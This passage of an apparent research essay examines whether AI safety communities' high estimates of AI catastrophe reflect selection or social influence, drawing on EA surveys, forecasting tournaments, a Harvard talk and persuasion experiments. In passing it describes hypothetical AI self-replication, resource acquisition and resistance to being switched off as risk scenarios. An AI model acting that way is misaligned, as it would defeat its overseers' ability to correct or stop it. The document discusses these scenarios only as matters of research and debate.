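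The share of respondents who were highly engaged grew from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, which would have raised AI's average rating even if nobody had changed their mind. But the analysts report that the rating rose among both the more and the less engaged, so the change in the mix of respondents doesn't fully explain the increase. Because the samples were different, newcomers who already cared about AI could have produced the rise in both groups.

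### What members remember

In 2019 the organisers asked people whether the cause they prioritised most had changed since they first became involved. Rethink Charity reports that 42% of the 1,944 people who answered said it had. Of the 784 who named their original cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change.

The survey had no direct question about which cause people had switched to. Rethink Charity inferred this from another question, in which respondents had to choose one broad cause from a short list. Just over half of those who had switched chose the long-term future. That choice may not match their real priority, since nearly half of the people who rated climate change a top priority also chose the long-term future.

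Among everyone who chose the long-term future, 55% had changed cause since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose poverty. This is probably the best available estimate of how many of the movement's longtermists acquired their present priority after joining and how many arrived with it, and it suggests that neither group is small. But some of the 55% may have moved from one longtermist cause to another, such as from nuclear war to AI, and some of the other 45% may have read LessWrong for years before they considered themselves involved.

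People who had started with poverty or animal welfare spread out over many causes. AI was the most common destination, but well under half chose it. If the movement mainly pressured its members to agree about AI, their choices would probably have been more uniform. It looks more like people considered several arguments and found different ones convincing, although they were choosing from causes the movement already discussed.

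Members who had changed cause had belonged for only slightly longer than those who had not, an average of 3.6 years compared with 3.2. Most members had kept their original cause whatever year they joined, except those who joined in two particular years, about half of whom had changed. Many of the changes may therefore have happened soon after people joined, too early for a panel of existing members to capture.

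All of this relies on memory, which can understate or overstate how much people changed. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were, which would hide some changes. But effective altruists tend to admire people who change their minds in response to evidence, so someone who once cared about several causes might remember converting from one to another. The organisers could check by comparing people's 2019 recollections with the same people's answers from 2015 or 2017, but they do not seem to have published such a comparison.

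Highly engaged members were more likely to have changed their minds, with odds about 1.9 times those of less engaged members. Contact with the movement could have changed their views. But a member who switches from poverty to AI will also find more of the movement's jobs and grants open to them, which can increase their contact with it. A survey that measures engagement after the switch can't show which came first.

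### Who leaves

The recollections also come only from people who were still answering in 2019, and many people had left effective altruism by then. The organisers estimated that about 60% of effective altruists remain after four or five years, by comparing how many people took each early survey with how many later respondents said they had joined by that year. Giving What We Can found in 2014 that 5.8% of its members stopped donating each year. At that rate, about 74% would still be donating after five years.

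If the organisers' estimate is right, about 40% leave, the same proportion as in the invented example of selective exit. With that many leaving, selective exit could matter a great deal, depending on how much the leavers' views differ from those of the people who stay. Nobody appears to have measured the leavers' risk estimates.

The surveys contain signs that doubters leave. In 2019, a difference in cause preferences was the second most common reason people gave for their declining interest in the movement over the past year. Supporters of longtermism were also more satisfied with the movement in 2020. One reader of that year's results knew many people who had lost interest partly because they thought the movement was replacing concrete help with speculation about the future.

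More people were pulling back by the winter of 2023–24, when Rethink Priorities found that 39% of respondents had reduced their engagement over the previous year. Their complaints included the movement's choice of causes and too much emphasis on AI, but also its leadership and lack of diversity. The survey also came about a year after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. The 39% therefore can't be read as a count of people who pulled back because of AI. The survey would also mostly have missed people who had lost interest completely.

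One of the organisers guessed that people usually drift away from effective altruism for mundane reasons, such as graduating, having children, moving or finding a new interest. Such departures would not change the group's average level of concern about AI much. Some of the most worried members may leave too, since a researcher working full-time on AI safety can stop identifying with the movement without becoming less afraid of AI.

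In a discussion of the 2020 results, one of the survey's analysts described a way to estimate how much selective exit matters. Researchers would use the rate at which members report switching to longtermist causes to predict how many people who joined in a given year should still favour other causes. If the actual number is lower, some of them have probably left. The analyst expected many complications, and no result seems to have been published. The switching rate comes from people who stayed, so if people who switched were more likely to stay, the rate would be too high and the calculation would miss some departures.

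### Studies that nobody has published

No later version of the 2015–2017 panel appears to report changes in views on AI, although the organisers have had the data to build one. Of the people who gave an email address in 2017, 27% used the same address to take the 2018 survey, a higher return rate after one year than the first panel had after two. The organisers have asked about engagement since 2019, so if enough people answered in several years, they could check whether members usually become more engaged before or after they start to prioritise AI. A panel that began in 2019 would also cover the release of ChatGPT, when news about AI reached nearly everyone.

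The LessWrong census could help where the EA Survey can't, because it asks for the probability of a global catastrophe. Its organiser has kept an identification key that sometimes lets him match a person's answers across years, and he is interested in whether contact with the community makes people more rational. In 2024, 140 respondents said they had taken an earlier census. But he does not appear to have published matched estimates of catastrophe, and the 2023 question was apparently reversed, which would make that year's answers awkward to use. He also acknowledges having no good way to separate the community's effect from selection, since he can't realistically pay a random group of people to spend six years on LessWrong.

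No AI safety fellowship seems to have published risk estimates from both accepted and rejected applicants, collected when they applied and again later. This would be the most informative of the missing studies, because the rejected applicants would provide the comparison group that the 2015–2017 panel lacked. The fellowships already have both groups' names and email addresses.

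## Forecasters and AI specialists before and after long debates

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict the future, has twice recorded people's risk estimates before and after long debates with others who disagreed. Both projects tested whether hearing the case for and against AI catastrophe, with plenty of time to think about it, is enough to change people's minds. If it is, members of AI safety networks might be concerned simply because they have heard the arguments. Neither project tested the effect of joining a network.

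### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

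The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts about extinction, so they rewarded accuracy on questions with earlier answers, as well as written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants also had to predict one another's long-range forecasts. Everyone therefore had a reason to explain their own views well and to understand the other side's.

At the end of the debates, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for specialists and 2.13% for superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that specialists were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the difference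 was much larger for AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side of the debate materially changed the other's views in four months. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions where nobody will ever prove them wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run.

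That pattern could also come from a consistent view of AI. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses humans should give unremarkable forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. But the same people also overestimated how much AI risk other participants would forecast, which is harder to explain this way. A person who talks mostly to worried people could easily make this mistake, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI had made a similar one about his own field.

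Peter McCluskey, a participant, wrote afterwards that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype. He had come unprepared to argue with them. The tournament may therefore have been a poor test of the best arguments for concern. Another participant thought that teams became less active over the months. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and had to consider them alongside a dozen other questions.

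### Who the specialists were

The specialists were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the two groups could therefore be a gap between people inside and outside the networks, rather than between specialists and generalists.

The medians and attendance figures don't show how much of the gap would remain without the people who had attended a meetup, because that depends on what those people answered. Suppose 42 of every 100 AI specialists had attended one, the same share as among the specialists in general. About 50 of the 100 gave at least 3%, since the median was 3%. If all 42 attendees were among those 50, only 8 of the other 58 gave 3% or more, and the median for those 58 could be as low as the superforecasters'. If the attendees answered like everyone else,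 removing them would leave the median at 3%.

A commenter on the EA Forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* argued that the median risk estimate among all AI experts is probably lower than among those in the tournament, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to volunteer. The commenter also warned against assuming that good forecasters in general share the superforecasters' low estimates. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, had published much higher estimates in September 2022. Several of its members have close ties to effective altruism, so skilled forecasters can also belong to the networks.

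A later project by the Institute supports the suspicion about volunteers. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys a group of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In 2026, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. Both figures are below the 12% that the tournament's AI specialists gave without assuming rapid progress, even though AI advanced enormously between the two surveys. The most likely reason seems to be a difference in who took part, although governments had also begun to pay attention to AI risk by then, which may have lowered the experts' estimates.

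The panel could also provide the comparison group missing from the surveys of effective altruists. Its experts follow AI closely, but most have no tie to Berkeley or Oxford. If the Institute keeps asking the same experts the same risk question, their answers will show how much such people change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Institute organised a second debate, with fewer people and much more support. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptical and eleven concerned people took part.

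The sceptics had all taken part in the tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. To find the concerned group, the organisers first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, for recommendations. They then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew about AI, including people at Rethink Priorities and the research group Epoch. They wanted people who would probably put the risk above 10% and could argue for that view clearly.

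The organisers chose people in order to create a gap between the groups, so its size is not evidence about AI researchers or forecasters at large, but the project can show whether the gap shrank.

Participants worked hard to understand each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side listed them.

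Everyone estimated the chance that AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. A future in which AI rules over a large and prosperous human population would not count. The concerned group's starting median was 25%, the same as that of the guests at the 2026 summit. But the summit's question also covered permanent disempowerment, so the concerned group was probably more worried than the guests.

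| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. It shrank proportionally less in log odds, with the concerned group's odds going from about 333 times the sceptics' to about 208 times. The most worried sceptic still ended with a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group.

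Most of that change came from the concerned group, and the debate may not have caused it. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out in March, and regulators were starting to respond. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought AI was more likely to take over without causing the kind of catastrophe the question described, and one gave no reason.

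Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth apparent rise only corrected a typing error. Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group that sat out the debate, so they could not tell how much the estimates would have changed without it. But the sceptics' estimates barely changed as a group, even though they had received far more material arguing for concern than they had before.

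### What the two groups disagreed about

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. The organisers wanted questions that would be answered by 2030, so that people could learn something before the end of the century. The participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and made quick forecasts on 33 of them.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely, and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. If it did not, the concerned group would become a little less worried, because years would have passed without these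 abilities appearing. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect any such question to make her much more worried. If she thought there was more than a one in ten chance that she would soon put the risk at 1% or higher, her estimate today would have to be above 0.1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. A consistent forecaster in her position would usually expect not to move over eight weeks, so her lack of movement is not by itself a sign of stubbornness.

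Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. But they disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics answered "never".

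The organisers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes, namely extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being because of AI. On these the groups were surprisingly close over a thousand years:

| When the first such outcome occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
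| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Medians of separate questions need not add up to 100%.) Many of the sceptics were concerned about AI. One said that a 1% risk was a high risk, and several found their own low figures worrying, given what was at stake.

The rest of the disagreement was about what an advanced AI would want, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to early signs of danger. These disagreements reflected different habits of thought. Sceptics thought a long series of things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while concerned participants thought a long series of things would have to go right for it to survive. Sceptics relied on the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group on the example of the large animals that died out after humans reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust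 a theoretical argument with many steps.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One thought the concerned group might not be especially drawn to theory, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts more of the same can point to the past. Another accepted this but thought it did not help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader thought that if the case for danger could not bring good forecasters even to an estimate of 1% or 2%, that was a strong sign the case was too weak.

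That inference is reasonable, but it depends on superforecasters being good judges of this kind of question. They earned their reputation mostly on political and economic events less than two years away, where expecting little change is often a good strategy. Nobody has shown that either the same habits or theoretical arguments work for forecasting a new technology over 75 years.

Some of these habits may reflect temperament. The sceptics spent more time on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more emails, so the Institute thought they might be more conscientious. Early reviewers wondered whether the concerned group was more open to new experiences. If so, temperament could be one of the hidden traits that make selection look like influence. This is only a hypothesis, because there were just 22 participants and some were paid for fewer hours than others.

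### Whom each group would follow

Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. If that happened, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate to 1%.

For the concerned group, the question was whether at least three of five AI safety researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%. The median sceptic's estimate would not change, and seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so he saw no reason to follow them if they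 changed their minds.

The concerned group's trust was slightly less one-sided than the other group's. Its members would give some weight to superforecasters changing their minds, though much less than to safety researchers doing so.

These answers are some of the most direct evidence that risk estimates depend on whom people trust, but they don't show that people copy their friends. Three respected researchers would probably halve their estimates only if they had seen something important, such as a method for making AI safe, and a participant could expect the same discovery to persuade them too. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than deference, but say that future work is needed to separate the two. In either case, someone who trusts AI safety researchers will react to different news from someone who trusts superforecasters, so two people could read the same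 newspapers for years and come to disagree more.

People's predictions of how they would change their minds are also unreliable. The concerned participants mostly did not expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, yet policy news was the most common reason they gave for changing them. Their answers to hypothetical questions could also be unstable. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two deadly AI incidents of increasing size would raise the risk to 37%. When they spent about an hour on much the same question, the median was 17%, which was below their starting estimate.

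### How far the result reaches

The two debates count against a simple version of the influence explanation, in which the arguments alone soon make any careful person very worried. Eleven intelligent people spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments, explained them accurately and still put the risk at around 0.1%. Something besides the arguments must therefore explain why some members of AI safety networks put it at 25%, such as different assumptions they already held or trust they gained through the networks in the people making the arguments.

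But the sceptics in the second debate were among the hardest people to persuade that the Institute could have chosen. They had already spent months in the tournament and still put the risk below 1% at the end. Anyone the tournament had convinced of a 5% risk, for example, would not have qualified. The concerned participants also had well-developed views, and many worked on the subject. A student at their first reading group has no public forecast to defend and no settled opinion.

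The participants had also heard much of the material before. Someone who has already considered an argument and found it weak has no reason to change their mind when someone else repeats it. An experiment on people who had never heard the case for AI risk could produce much larger changes, as could a one-sided event such as a book talk.

Academics in other fields change their minds only somewhat more readily in such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with opponents on a disputed question said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% called the matter complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. The stalemate over AI is therefore fairly typical of experts who have already taken sides.

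Settled beliefs can sometimes change quickly. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot substantially and durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by answering each person's own reasons with evidence. Conspiracy theories usually make claims about the past that facts can contradict. The sceptics and the concerned group already agreed on most of the available facts, and claims about 2100 can't be checked yet. Their disagreement may have survived because neither side had evidence that could contradict the other's view.

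The debates provide the least evidence about slow social influence. Eighty hours of debate is as much time as two people spend together in sixteen weeks if they have an hour's lunch every working day, and in an office like Trajan House or Constellation they would continue for several years. The participants were also paid to disagree politely. A sceptic who kept her estimate at 0.1% risked no friendship, job or invitation, and went back to her ordinary life when the video call ended. The organisers had also put her on a team of sceptics, where keeping a low estimate was normal.

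A fair test of social influence would put people with unsettled views among worried colleagues for a long time. The Bennington students were in roughly that position among their liberal teachers, and many of them changed their views. The Institute's results don't make a similar effect in Berkeley unlikely.

### Which group forecast AI progress better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers, so the organisers could compare the groups' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. The comparison covered every subject in the tournament, from climate change to nuclear weapons.

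On AI, both groups expected too little, and superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that language models actually achieved on three standard tests:

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
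| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The specialists gave each result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Better language models improve on all three tests at once, so the results are not three independent pieces of evidence that the specialists forecast better. Both groups also expected AI to take longer than it did to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but an AI first reached it in July 2025.

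Later forecasts had the same fault. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies were already earning $100 billion a year in July.

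Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and so belongs to one of the networks, but he still underestimated how fast AI would improve. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

It is tempting to conclude that the people who were more nearly right about AI progress are also right about extinction. However, a risk estimate combines at least two judgements:

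chance of catastrophe = chance of powerful AI × chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives

In the 2023 debate, both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. Nearly all their disagreement was about how likely it would be to cause a catastrophe if it arrived. If we treat each group's medians as one person's views, and assume that only powerful AI could cause such a catastrophe, the sceptics put that chance at about 0.11% and the concerned group at about 28%. If the sceptics had been certain that powerful AI would arrive this century, their overall estimate would have risen only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

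The date of arrival within the century could matter more than that, because an early arrival leaves less time to make AI safe and more time for something to go wrong. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled if they assumed that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Quadrupling their estimate of 0.38% gives about 1.5%. An error about when AI will arrive could therefore explain a good part of the gap in the tournament, but a superforecaster's estimate would have to much more than quadruple to reach the level common in Berkeley.

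Participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about whether faster AI progress would be bad news. The organisers asked how their risk estimates would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, which would probably take very capable AI. Ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight less worried and four neither. The eight reasoned that people who could get so much useful work out of AI must have learned to control it. The concerned group also did not always expect faster progress than the sceptics. It gave a 10% chance that AI would reach a milestone in solving new mathematical problems by 2030, while the sceptics gave 20% and said that reaching it would hardly change their risk estimates.

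The poor record of forecasts of AI progress still counts against some of the sceptics' arguments. Several sceptics argued that 2100 was too soon for a dangerous AI, that experts underestimate how hard human-level AI is, or that new technology always spreads more slowly than its makers expect. They should now be less sure of those arguments. If a sceptic's timetable for the next thousand years is right except that everything happens several times faster, much of the danger expected after 2100 moves into this century. But test scores are weak evidence about how hard it would be to kill everyone, what goals an AI would have or how strongly society would respond.

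In the Institute's expert panel, superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about lesser AI disasters, so their low estimates of extinction also don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. They seem to expect serious accidents but to doubt that any will cause human extinction.

The networks' high estimates might also be explained by insiders knowing more. Specialists did predict AI progress better than superforecasters, which fits that explanation. But across the tournament's participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between people's accuracy on questions about the next three years and their beliefs about existential risk over the next seventy-five.

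## Estimates before and after talks, interviews and courses

Most of the forecasters in the 2023 debate had settled views before it began, and weeks of argument barely changed the sceptics' minds. People newer to the subject may be easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The audience gave risk estimates before and after the talk. Soares published the results with the moderator, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard.

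### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an event at which Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. About 180 people came. 129 filled in the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

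The main question was AI Impacts' 2023 question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no time limit. Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". With each answer counted as the midpoint of its range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The paper also reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look about three times as large. The median answer moved only from one range (40–60%) to the next (60–80%). Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and six moved down.

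Newcomers changed the most:

| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The difference between newcomers and better-informed people is much clearer. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds may have been more likely to say they had known little before.

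Before the talk, estimates did not clearly differ between newcomers and people who knew the arguments well, so reading the networks' literature can't be the main reason the audience was so worried. Already being alarmed is an obvious reason for someone who knows little about AI risk to spend an evening on a book with that title.

### Dividing the gap

The Harvard results can illustrate how to divide the gap between selection and influence. AI researchers' mean estimate was 16.2% in 2023, and the audience's was about 34 points higher before the event. The event added about 6 points, for a final gap of about 41. By this measure, roughly five-sixths of the gap existed before Soares spoke. Using odds instead of percentage points gives a similar result. With medians, however, the audience started 45 points above the researchers and rose by 20, so the event accounts for almost a third of the gap.

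Some of the 34 points come from differences between the surveys. The audience was told to assume that nobody restrains the AI companies, which removes one of the main ways a catastrophe might be avoided and probably raised their answers. The researchers could write any number, whereas the audience had to choose a range. AI also advanced a great deal between the surveys, which were more than two years apart, so the same researchers might have given higher answers in 2026.

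The starting figure may also reflect earlier influence, since 73 of the 89 people had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments.

Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other surveys had used the same sentence word for word, so differences in wording do not affect the comparison. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, and 70% of American voters agreed in 2023. In the audience, 93% agreed before the event and 96% after it. The audience was therefore very unusual from the start, although agreeing with that sentence requires much less worry than estimating the risk at 50%.

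The 6-point rise is a better measurement than the 34, because little else could have changed people's minds in about an hour. It still depends on who filled in both surveys. Forty people answered only the first, and some may have left early because they were unconvinced. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey was about 4 points. That average would be zero only if the 40 people's estimates had fallen by about 14 points on average.

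### Persuaded or polite

Kestin and Soares had both been on stage, and the audience knew what Soares believed. Someone who has just listened to him for an hour may choose a higher range out of politeness, or because the purpose of the survey seems obvious. In their study, they acknowledge this pressure and point out that the answers were anonymous, which should have reduced it.

The answers give some reason to think that people responded to the arguments. Newcomers, who had the most to learn, raised their estimates the most. The experts did not raise theirs, as they should have if politeness were the whole explanation. However, newcomers also have the least basis for disagreeing with a speaker, so they may have deferred to him.

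Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and regard this as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs. This is weak evidence because a persuasive speaker can make people surer of a conclusion whether or not the argument is good. Newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after one evening, although specialists have disagreed about the question for years.

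A similar talk by an equally able sceptic would be a good test of whether newcomers were following whoever had spoken last. A 12-point drop in their estimates would suggest that they were. The results also don't show how long the change lasted, because people answered the second survey straight after the event. That survey collected no personal information, so it would be difficult to find them again.

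### Interviews with AI researchers in 2022

A better test of lasting change took place before the release of ChatGPT. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented two arguments for concern: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Gates then discussed the researchers' objections.

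Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied, according to Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. Asked "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", 51% said yes. Even if it had no lasting effect on the other 15 researchers, the share among all 97 would be about 43%. That is a lot for a single conversation, and the high response rate makes nonresponse bias a minor worry.

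But a researcher could truthfully answer yes to this question after becoming more worried, becoming less worried or learning that a field called AI alignment existed. Gates did not collect risk estimates before and after the interviews. The researchers also replied by email to the person who had interviewed them, so they had more reason to be polite than the anonymous audience at Harvard.

Researchers who said at the end of the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people), though the same people might have said yes both times out of politeness. Politeness is a harder explanation to apply to the transcripts. Thirty researchers said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, but nine of them also gave a date for it during the same conversation. In the four of these cases that Gates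 and a colleague checked, the researcher gave the date after saying "never". However, people can agree that powerful AI is possible without expecting a catastrophe.

Gates could not use people's sympathy with the arguments or their expectations about AI to predict whom the interview would affect. The effect may have been larger on people new to AI safety, but Gates thought it hard to tell. About 15% of those who replied said the interview had led them to do something new in their work. None of these people had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment.

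These interviews are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022, many AI researchers had never heard anyone make the case for AI risk in person, and 59% of Gates's interviewees had not heard of AI alignment. Few researchers today are new to these arguments, so the same conversation would probably change fewer minds.

### Experiments with headlines and articles

Survey experiments can rule out selection by randomly assigning what people read. The largest is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three online experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across topics.

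People who read five headlines about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing those risks than people who read nothing. The effect was small but evidently real. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the difference was 0.31, which could be chance given how many effects Hoes and Gilardi tested.

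Some of that effect may have come from people feeling more negative about AI in general. In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk also led people to rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which those headlines did not cover. The increase was 0.18, about two-thirds of the increase for existential risks. It was smaller and less certain when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test.

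Experts reacted even less. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports small shifts towards concern that could be due to chance. Experts who read a *Wired* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction responded much like those who read Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, so the shifts may come from answering the same questions twice. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The 24 who stopped may also have been the most irritated by the reading.

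Studies without a comparison group report larger effects. In *AI X-risk in the News*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of existential risks, asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10 before and after a news item. An item from the *Economist* raised the median by more than 2.5 points. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned after reading an article about superintelligence for three minutes. A good article may well be more persuasive than five headlines, but people who answer the same question just before and after reading an alarming text can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find.

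In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's study at Oxford, 1,200 Americans were shown messages with different emotional appeals. Fear and the credibility of the message were the main factors in raising their perception of risk. Credibility could be a sensible reason to change one's mind, while fear adds no evidence, but both would look the same in a before-and-after survey.

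Raising people's concern does not necessarily bring them into a movement. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them. People responded more to messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. If the prospect of extinction motivates few people to act, those who join a network because of it were probably unusual already.

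### Courses, fellowships and conferences

Taking a course is more like joining a network than reading a headline is, because courses last for weeks and introduce people to each other. Course organisers mostly measure participants' careers. In 2022, the team behind BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI safety courses, received 450 applications for an alignment course and offered places to 342 people. The team judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety, and by early 2024 it counted 123.

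According to the team, 85 of those 105 people (about four in five) had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety, so the course may have helped them act on that ambition sooner but did not give it to them. The other 20 had other plans or none, and the team believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

Even the figure of 20 is uncertain, because ChatGPT came out between the two counts and made careers in AI safety more attractive to everyone. The 108 applicants who received no offer would have been a useful comparison group. The organisers also did not reliably know who attended in 2022, so the 342 include an unknown number of people who dropped out.

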